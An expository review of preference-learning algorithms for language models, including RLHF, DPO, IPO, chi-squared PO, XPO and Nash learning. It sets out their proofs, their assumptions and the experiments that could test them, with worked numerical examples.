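# Testing theoretically motivated preference-learning algorithms for language models

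## How language models learn from comparisons

Preference learning is the part of a language model's training in which the model learns from comparisons. A person, or another model in their place, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Training then makes responses like the better one more likely. This stage comes late in training, after pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a vast body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of later training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, a gambling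 law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Researchers call those later stages post-training, and Lambert divides them by method. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons, and mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, applies to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or coding.

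Many algorithms for the preference stage come with a mathematical argument, such as a proof that the algorithm reaches the best possible model or that it needs few comparisons. These proofs concern idealised learners, so experiments are needed to test how well their conclusions hold for language models trained on real comparisons.

### Pairs, policies and scores

Preference-learning algorithms train language models on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that the judge preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.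 The label records which response the judge preferred but not by how much, so slight and strong preferences look the same in the data.

The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over responses. We write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Longer responses have tiny probabilities (200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹), so the formulas below use logarithms and ratios between two models' probabilities. The second model in those ratios is the reference policy, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally just after instruction fine-tuning.

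To get from labels to something a computer can optimise, nearly all of these methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

```
P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while gaps of 1, 2 and 4 give the higher-scoring response a 73%, 88% and 98% chance. Each extra point in the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102. Much of the mathematics below relies on the fact that adding a constant to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions.

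Zeng and colleagues take one justification for the formula from the economics of choice. It assumes that the judge perceives each response's true score plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Disagreement between judges then counts as noise around a shared score. The model also requires consistent rankings, which rules out cycles where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Whether human choices fit this pattern is an empirical question with its own literature.

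### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, starts from a model that already follows instructions. That model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and human labellers compare them. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. In the usual design this is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. For each pair, writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the training loss is

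```
loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )
```

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the judge's choice. It is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Minimising the average loss over all pairs raises winners' scores relative to losers'. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

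Next, the developers train the policy to score well. Simply maximising the score would be a mistake, because the reward model has only seen responses of the kind that the starting model writes, and far from those its scores mean little. So the objective includes a penalty for straying:

```
maximise   expected reward  −  β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A divergence of 10 means that the trained policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference. With β = 0.1, a divergence of that size subtracts one point of reward. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference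 to increase its reward. Another reason for the penalty, given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Both terms of this objective are averages over all possible responses. There are far too many responses to compute these averages exactly, so training uses samples. The policy generates some responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network in small steps to make the higher-scoring responses more probable.

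On paper, however, the objective has an exact solution:

```
π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

The optimal policy, π_opt, multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and divides the result by a normalising constant Z(x). This constant is the sum of those products over every response to the prompt x, so the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π_opt ) for each prompt, where π is the policy being trained. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximises the objective.

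A toy case with three possible responses shows the effect of β.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 36% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 59% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 5% | 1% | practically 0 |

Z(x) is a sum of three numbers when there are three responses, but for a language model it has a term for every string the model could write. The formula therefore describes the optimum but doesn't give a practical way to reach it.

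### From the closed form to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a use for the formula anyway. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts by solving the closed-form solution for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )  +  β log Z(x)
```

The intractable constant is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same number for both responses. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

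```
r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )  −  β log( π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )
```

Everything on the right-hand side is a probability that a language model can compute for a given response. The last step is to replace π_opt, which is unknown, with the policy π under training, and to put the difference into the same loss that the reward model used:

```
DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )  −  β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )
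```

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratios for one pair are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its probability under the reference, and the rejected response about a twentieth of its probability under the reference. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the policy, read as a reward model, predicts a 62% probability that the chosen response is preferred. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the prediction is 50% for every pair. To reach 98% at this β, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 40.

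The size of the training step depends on how wrong the prediction is. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to the probability the policy still gives to the rejected response being preferred. That probability is 0.38 in the worked pair and would be 0.02 at a margin of 4. When they left the weight out, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't ensure that the chosen response becomes more likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, even though both responses have become less likely. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that where the lost probability goes is not well understood.

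DPO now has many variants, which change the loss, the treatment of the reference policy, or the assumed form of preferences. These methods are collectively called direct alignment algorithms.

### Offline and online training

An offline algorithm learns from a fixed set of response pairs. DPO in its original form is offline, so the model generates no responses during training. An online algorithm has the model generate new responses throughout training and learns from judgments of them. Standard RLHF mixes the two, since it trains a reward model on a fixed set of human labels and then uses it to score new responses during reinforcement learning. DPO can also run online if a person or, more often, a model keeps labelling new pairs from the current policy.

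The policy changes during training, so it may start to write responses unlike any in the original data, and an offline method gets no feedback on those responses. The fixed pairs may also have differed from the model's own writing from the start. DPO's recipe calls for pairs produced by the reference policy, but Rafailov and colleagues could not always follow it. Their summarisation data came from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue they had no matching starting model, so they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Later practice departs further from this recipe. Lambert describes two models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose chosen responses came from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and whose rejected responses came from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B.

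### Win rate

Most experiments in this field report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to an alternative. The alternative may come from a rival model, an earlier version of the same model or a person. The judge is often a language model rather than a person, because human judgments are slower and more expensive to collect.

In the DPO experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best setting. Rafailov and colleagues also compared the two methods directly. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concision as well as content, and 47% of the time with a plainer prompt, which would make PPO the winner. The human figure comes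 from 272 responses, so its standard error is about 3 points even if every response is independent. A four-point lead in win rate is therefore weak evidence until one knows the judge, the prompt's wording and the number of comparisons.

Win rate also differs from the RLHF objective that the theory analyzes, because the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. An algorithm can raise its win rate by letting the model drift further, without doing any better on the objective.

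### Why a theorem needs testing

A preference-learning algorithm is theoretically motivated when someone has derived it from a theorem, or proved a theorem about it, under stated assumptions. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues prove that, "under mild assumptions", any reward function compatible with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of the form β log( π / π_ref ) for some policy π. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Training the policy in place of a reward model therefore doesn't limit which of these preferences can be represented. The theorem doesn't establish what a policy will learn from a finite set of pairs, but other algorithms come with guarantees about this.

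Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example of how DPO's assumptions can fail. Only three responses exist. The reference policy gives half its probability to the first, half to the second and none to the third, and the data contain a single pair, in which the first beats the second. RLHF ends with all its probability on the first response. It can never move to the third, because the closed-form solution multiplies the reference probability, which is zero for that response. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second response has no probability left, however the rest is divided between the first and the third. A policy that nearly always gives the third response, which appears in no comparison, can therefore score as well as one that always gives the first. This happens because the last step of the derivation replaces the optimal policy with a freely trained one and drops the requirement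 that it be optimal for some reward. The example is extreme, since real language models give no response a probability of exactly zero, but a milder version of the problem is normal in offline training, where the pairs leave out most possible responses.

A theorem can also be true but too weak to be useful. Many guarantees bound an algorithm's shortfall against the best policy by something like C × √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that determine a response's score, and C is a constant from the proof. If d is 4,096, n is 60,000 and C is 10, the bound is about 2.6. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound adds no information. The algorithm may still do very well, but the proof doesn't explain why.

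The algorithm in a proof also differs from the program that people run. Proofs often assume an exact optimum at each step, while the program takes a limited number of gradient steps on a network with billions of parameters. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a "significant gap" between typical training setups and their theoretical models. It adds that guarantees about the equilibrium of a game hold only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium, and that even a good bound on average error leaves room for single bad mistakes.

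Experiments can test these claims in settings that range from close to the proof to close to everyday use. The closest to the proof are small problems, with few enough responses that a computer can work out the best policy and measure how far an algorithm falls short of it. In a more realistic setting, researchers train real language models against a simulated judge, a trained model whose scores are defined as the true quality, so that they can see when the learned score diverges from it. Other experiments give rival algorithms the same data and the same amount of tuning, then compare the results on benchmarks. A related group varies where the responses come from, to find out how much fresh samples help when there are too many possible responses to search. Studies of human choices test the preference models themselves, sometimes without a language model. The remaining evidence comes from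 model judges, real users and the algorithms that developers keep in their own products. It is the closest to everyday use but the hardest to trace back to a theorem, because the data, the tuning and the starting model also affect the result.

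## What the proofs promise and what they assume

A proof about a preference-learning algorithm guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold, so an experiment that contradicts the conclusion shows that at least one assumption failed. The proofs in this field support four main claims. Training directly on preference pairs can reach the same policy as RLHF. Discounting scores that have little data behind them prevents over-optimisation. Deliberately trying responses whose quality is uncertain reduces the number of labels needed. Finally, a learner can find a policy that no other policy beats, even if preferences follow no consistent ranking.

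### When DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF

DPO trains a network in place of RLHF's optimal policy, so the two methods can agree only if the network can represent that policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) formally assume that, for every reward function within given bounds, the set of policies under consideration contains the optimal one. They add that the derivation of DPO's loss already needs this assumption.

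With a finite number of pairs there is also an error term. Viano and colleagues quote a guarantee for DPO that has this form:

```
shortfall  ≤  constant × R × exp(2R) × √( C_max × log(|Π| / δ) / N )
```

Rewards run from 0 to R, N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage term C_max comes from a coefficient that every policy has:

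```
C(π) = average of  π(y | x) / π_data(y | x)  over responses that π writes
```

Here π_data is the policy that generated the responses in the data. Suppose it generates responses A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A policy that always generates A then has a coefficient of 2, and one that always generates C has a coefficient of 5. If π_data generates some response once in a million attempts, a policy that always generates that response has a coefficient of a million. C_max is the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, so the guarantee is strong only if the data cover the responses of every policy that training might produce, including bad ones.

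On a small problem with good coverage and a flexible policy, a test should show DPO and RLHF approaching the same policy as the number of preference pairs, N, grows. The bound on DPO's shortfall halves each time N quadruples. With poor coverage, the shortfall may be large, but it doesn't have to be, because the bound is only an upper limit.

Near-certain preferences cause trouble even with perfect coverage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher score than its rival, and no value of β can hold back an infinite reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that a separately learned reward model is a source of regularisation, which DPO removes, so DPO may end with a policy that always gives the same response. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation, or IPO, in 2023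 to avoid this. IPO maximises the probability of winning:

```
maximise   P( π's response preferred to μ's response )  −  β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

The policy μ is a fixed opponent, usually the source of the data. IPO is a case of a more general objective, set out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), that applies a non-decreasing function to the preference probability. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged. Using the log-odds instead would recover RLHF's objective whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always keeps some weight. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) draws the same contrast with DPO, whose implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

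The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(P/β), where P is the response's chance of beating μ, and then normalises. For training on pairs, the objective turns into a squared loss:

```
IPO loss = ( log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )  −  log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )  −  1/(2β) )²
```

DPO's loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the difference between the two log-ratios grows, while IPO's is lowest at a fixed difference. The next table shows where each loss would settle for a prompt with only two responses, unlimited labels and β = 0.1.

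| Share of labels favouring the better response | Log-ratio difference under DPO | Log-ratio difference under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 99.99% | 92 | 5.0 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

On unanimous labels, DPO's difference should keep growing throughout training, and IPO's should settle at 1/(2β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO's target is a margin over the reference policy's log-ratio. A target of 5 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the winner over the loser by about 148. If the reference policy starts with the loser more than 148 times as likely as the winner, perfect IPO training still leaves the loser more likely. *Preference as Reward* notes that IPO also shares DPO's weakness of controlling only the ratio between the two responses.

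IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but its optimum depends on how the competing responses are sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit map from the preferences, the sampling strategy and the reference policy to the policy IPO produces. Suppose three responses beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. If the competing responses are split equally among the three, each wins half the time and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If 80% are rock and 10% each are paper and scissors, paper wins 85% of the time, rock 50% and scissors 15%, so IPO moves towards paper. Two teams with the same human judges but different samplers could therefore train towards different policies.

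### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

DPO's guarantee needs such broad coverage because offline training gets no new labels to show when the learned score overrates a rare response. A pessimistic algorithm lowers scores that have little support in the data. In theory, the data then need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, a condition known in reinforcement-learning theory as single-policy concentrability.

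Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to do this job. Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, regularises with the chi-squared divergence, which has a simple link to coverage:

```
χ²( π ‖ π_ref ) = ½ × ( C(π) − 1 ),   with π_ref in the place of π_data
```

Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference gives once in a million attempts, and otherwise matches the reference. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because it averages logarithms, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.008 points of reward. If the reward model overrates that response by one point, the move gains 0.01 points, which is more than the penalty. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 50, which gives a penalty of 5 points at the same β.

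χPO changes one line of DPO's code. DPO takes β log z as the implied reward of a response, where z is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and repeating DPO's derivation gives β(z + log z) instead. Suppose the labels imply that a response's reward is 10β higher than that of another response whose z is 1. To fit this difference, DPO must make the first response about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference, whereas χPO must make it about 8.8 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO under single-policy concentrability. When data are scarce, χPO should therefore give rare responses much less probability than DPO does, and the true quality of its responses should hold up better as training continues.

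*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to achieve pessimism. Its theoretical algorithm maximizes the policy's reward under a reward function chosen by an adversary. From the functions that fit the labels reasonably well, the adversary picks the one that gives the policy the lowest reward. A response therefore gains no advantage from a high score that only some of the plausible reward functions would give it.

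That looks hard to compute, since it involves two nested optimisations. But Liu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, one can swap their order, and the closed-form solution from RLHF then takes care of the inner one. The best attainable value of the RLHF objective is β log Z(x), and rearranging DPO's formula for the reward gives

```
β log Z(x)  −  r(x, y)  =  −β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )
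```

The left-hand side is how well the best policy does under r, relative to the reward of a baseline response y. The adversary minimizes this quantity, which by the right-hand side means making y more probable under π, as supervised fine-tuning on y does. The full objective becomes DPO's loss plus an ordinary imitation loss, usually on the preferred responses.

The shortfall against any comparison policy is guaranteed to be at most about C²√(K/N), where C measures how poorly the data cover that policy, K is the complexity of the set of reward functions, and N is the number of comparisons. Doubling C quadruples the bound, and offsetting that takes 16 times as many comparisons. Liu and colleagues also explain why adjusting β in DPO can't replace the imitation loss. β changes the size of each example's gradient, whereas the imitation loss changes its direction. In a three-response problem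 like the one Zeng and colleagues reproduce, the imitation loss rules out the stray solution.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier methods had already added a similar supervised term without this theory. Developers already had reasons to expect the term to improve benchmark scores, so a better score is weak support for the theorem. A sharper test is whether the gain is largest where coverage is worst, and whether the preferred responses keep their probability during training.

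### Optimism and linear rewards

An online learner can choose what to compare next, and theorists model this choice as a dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly and gets feedback only on the options it picks. In the dueling version, it picks two options each round and sees which one wins. For language models, each round starts with a prompt, the options are responses to it, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each response's probability of winning.

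No learner could try every response, so most of these proofs assume a linear reward:

```
r(x, y) = θ_1 φ_1(x, y) + θ_2 φ_2(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)
```

The learner knows the d features φ and must learn the weights θ. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. All responses share the same weights, so each comparison also gives information about responses that nobody has compared. The problem's difficulty then depends on d instead of the number of possible responses.

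*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) cites a regret bound of about d√T for this setting, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls as d/√T. The paper's fine-tuning dataset has 62,000 pairs. With that many rounds, d/√T is about 0.08 for 20 features and 16 for 4,096 features. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret per round cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 16 is uninformative.

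Optimistic algorithms achieve such bounds by adding a bonus to each response's estimated score. The bonus is large when past comparisons give little information about the response's features. It shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of relevant comparisons, so a hundred comparisons cut it to about a tenth. The learner then picks the response with the highest total. It loses nothing if that response is good, and if the response is bad, the comparison tends to lower its total, so the learner can't repeat the same mistake for long.

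Ji and colleagues go further and skip the label whenever the bonus is small, since the outcome is already nearly known. They prove a regret bound of about d²/Δ with about d²/Δ² labels, however many rounds there are. Here Δ is the smallest non-zero difference in reward between the best response and any other. Many answers to a prompt differ only by a comma or a synonym, and Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, point out that reward gaps in this setting can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the regret bound grow without limit. Scheid and colleagues avoid this by measuring only how far the final choices fall short of the best, and they select informative pairs before any labelling starts.

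The bonus for linear rewards needs a matrix of past features, which is awkward when the model itself is learning. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Xie and colleagues present XPO, a version that needs no such matrix. XPO adds one term to the online DPO loss, and setting that term's weight to zero gives back iterative DPO. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) that, among reward functions that fit the labels, the algorithm favours those under which the best policy would do very well. The added term is Liu and colleagues' adversarial term with the opposite sign. By the same identity, it makes baseline responses less probable and so pushes the policy towards responses it has not tried.

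With the same number of labels, XPO should find better policies than plain online DPO, especially when the starting model rarely produces good responses. But other proofs suggest that the bonus may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that regret grows only logarithmically in T for a learner that just samples from its current best policy. The KL penalty already spreads the learner's samples, because it keeps the probability of every response the reference might give above zero. According to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), every response keeps at least exp(−2B/β) of its reference probability when scores lie between −B and B. Under further conditions on the possible preferences, total regret stays below a fixed limit however large T gets.

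The drawback is the size of that spread. The regret bound in *Greedy Sampling* contains a factor of exp(1/β). *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes another term, which measured how long the learner can keep being surprised by a class of reward functions, but its bound still contains exp(2/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. Under these bounds, a bonus could still help when the penalty is weak, but there is less reason to expect it to help when the penalty is strong.

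### The factor that grows exponentially with the reward range

Many of the bounds above contain an exponential of the reward range, such as exp(2R) in the guarantee for DPO. The exponential appears because labels give information about preference probabilities, while the guarantees concern scores. Converting a small error in probability into an error in score requires dividing by the slope of the logistic function, σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), which is close to zero when one response is far better than the other.

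| Score gap | Chance that the better response wins | Slope | 1 / slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,028 |

At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about 4.5 of every 100,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11 it wins about 1.7. A learner using win–loss labels needs tens of thousands of comparisons of the same pair to distinguish these two gaps. It needs a few dozen to distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because the better response's share of wins rises from 50% to 73%.

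Li and colleagues define κ as the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs. Saha's earlier regret bound for linear dueling bandits is proportional to dκ√T, so a maximum gap of 10 multiplies it by about 22,000. Li and colleagues reduce this to d√(κT), so the same gap multiplies the bound by 148.

How much this matters depends on how lopsided preferences get. If no response ever beats another more than 95% of the time, κ is about 21. Chen and colleagues consider questions with a single correct answer, where a right response should nearly always beat a wrong one. Scheid and colleagues assume that features and weights each have length at most 1, so the reward gap between two responses is at most 2 and no response can win more than 88% of the time. This keeps κ under 10 but excludes cases where one response is clearly better.

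### Work that weakens or removes it

Chen and colleagues argue that the factor reflects a real weakness of some algorithms. If a learner keeps comparing its new responses with those of the old reference policy, the new ones soon win almost every time and the labels stop being informative. Two good responses have similar scores, where the slope of the preference curve is close to its maximum. The remedy is to compare the learner's responses with those of a policy that is nearly as good.

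The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages. In each stage, the policy plays against a fixed opponent and receives a bonus for its predicted chance of winning, instead of XPO's bonus for reward. The improved policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. A key lemma shows that, for responses scoring at most one point above the opponent's, the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability, which removes the exponential from the bound. Each stage improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, and about R stages suffice. The algorithm therefore needs about dR⁷/ε² samples to reach a shortfall of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

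A polynomial can still be larger than an exponential. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, which is less than exp(20) but far more than exp(10). The proof also assumes that preference probabilities are themselves linear in known features. Because the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model is not linear, satisfying both the model and this assumption may require a very large set of features.

In Chen and colleagues' own experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the difference was much smaller than the change in the bound might suggest. After three rounds, the win rates on held-out prompts were 72.4% for iterative DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO, as scored by the same judge that supplied the training labels. The implementation used a simplified bonus because sampling fresh responses for the full one was too slow. A second experiment tested the saturation argument more directly.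 Iterative DPO had a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the average rewards reported for the last round are in the opposite order, so the result is hard to rely on.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) removes the exponential from the regret but slows learning. Regret grows as T to the power (β+1)/(β+2) instead of 0.5. This exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. The paper conjectures that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable.

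A September 2026 result keeps the faster rate but not quite the clean constant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, pick one response greedily and choose its opponent optimistically from the reward functions that still fit the data. When both responses are close to the best, they are close to each other, so the comparison is informative. For linear rewards between −B and B, the regret is about

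```
d√(BT)  +  d²B² / slope(2B)²
```

The exponential now appears in a fixed term instead of the term that grows with T. With B = 5 and 20 features, the fixed term is about 5 trillion. Regret in this setting can't exceed 20 per round, so the bound becomes informative only after more than 200 billion comparisons. The algorithm must also search over all responses and all plausible reward functions in every round, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

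An algorithm adapted for a language model may omit the troublesome constant. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives, for linear rewards, a bonus proportional to 1/slope. The paper's practical algorithm instead scales the bonus with a median computed from past comparisons. The algorithm is still meant to favour poorly covered features, but its performance no longer tests the constant in the theorem.

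Viano and colleagues add to each label a rating of how much better the preferred response is. The learner can then distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 without waiting for the rare comparisons in which the worse response wins. They prove that accurate rating gaps remove the exponential factor and that moderate errors in the ratings do limited harm. They also write that the exponential factor affects all known methods that use rankings alone. SE-POPO appears to be a counterexample because it learns from rankings and chooses its opponents online, so the claim is safer if restricted to offline methods.

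Together, these proofs imply that when one response is far better than another, learning should stall against a fixed weak opponent but continue against one that improves with the learner. This prediction doesn't depend on the size of any constant.

### Equilibrium when no single score exists

Scores can't represent cyclic preferences, so Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023) looks for the equilibrium of a game instead of the highest-scoring policy. In this game, two policies answer the same prompt, and a general preference model gives the probability that one answer beats the other. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. In the version for language models, the objective also penalizes both policies for moving away from the reference policy.

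Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study this game with a preference model that is simple enough for proofs:

```
P( y1 preferred to y2 ) = σ( φ(y1)ᵀ Θ φ(y2) )
```

Each response has a list of d known features φ, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry, so the two responses' chances of winning add up to 100%. The model also allows functions other than σ.

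Two features are enough to produce a cycle. If three responses are represented as arrows of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and Θ has 2 and −2 off the diagonal, the product inside σ is twice the sine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1.73 for each neighbouring pair. Each response then beats the next 85% of the time, and the third beats the first at the same rate. Any policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to some rival 85% of the time. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, and every opponent wins exactly half of its comparisons against it. With a constant added to the features, the same formula includes the linear Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

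Lee and colleagues measure a policy by how far its score, including penalties, falls below one half against its best opponent. With any strongly convex penalty, such as the KL divergence, this shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated Θ. Without a penalty, the proof gives only a bound proportional to the error.

Lee and colleagues use this to derive a regret of about d⁴(log T)²/(β × C_min) for a learner that plays the Nash policy of its current estimate. The learner doesn't need optimism, but C_min must be positive, so the available responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. The factor d⁴ is 160,000 when the number of features, d, is 20, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ when it is 4,096. They also analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret depends less on d when Θ has a simple structure, but grows faster with T.

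IPO already optimises a win probability against a fixed opponent, and the two approaches coincide if the opponent is the policy itself. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that online IPO is equivalent to Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm.

If preferences follow a single score, the Nash policy without a penalty picks the highest-scoring response, so the equilibrium brings no benefit. The equilibrium should have an advantage only where preferences cycle, and that advantage should grow with the strength of the cycles.

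| Family | Main assumptions | Prediction that an experiment could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: DPO | Bradley–Terry preferences; the network can represent the optimum; the data cover every candidate policy | With full coverage, DPO and RLHF approach the same policy as pairs accumulate |
| Equivalence: IPO | A fixed opponent supplies the comparisons; no Bradley–Terry model needed | On unanimous labels, the log-ratio difference settles at 1/(2β), while DPO's keeps growing |
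| Pessimism: χPO, DPO plus a supervised loss | Bradley–Terry preferences; the data cover one good policy | On thin data, true quality declines less than under DPO, with the largest benefit where coverage is worst |
| Optimism: linear dueling bandits, XPO | Bradley–Terry preferences; a linear reward, or another known class that contains the true one; a limited reward range | With equal labels, a bonus beats plain online sampling, most clearly where good responses are rare |
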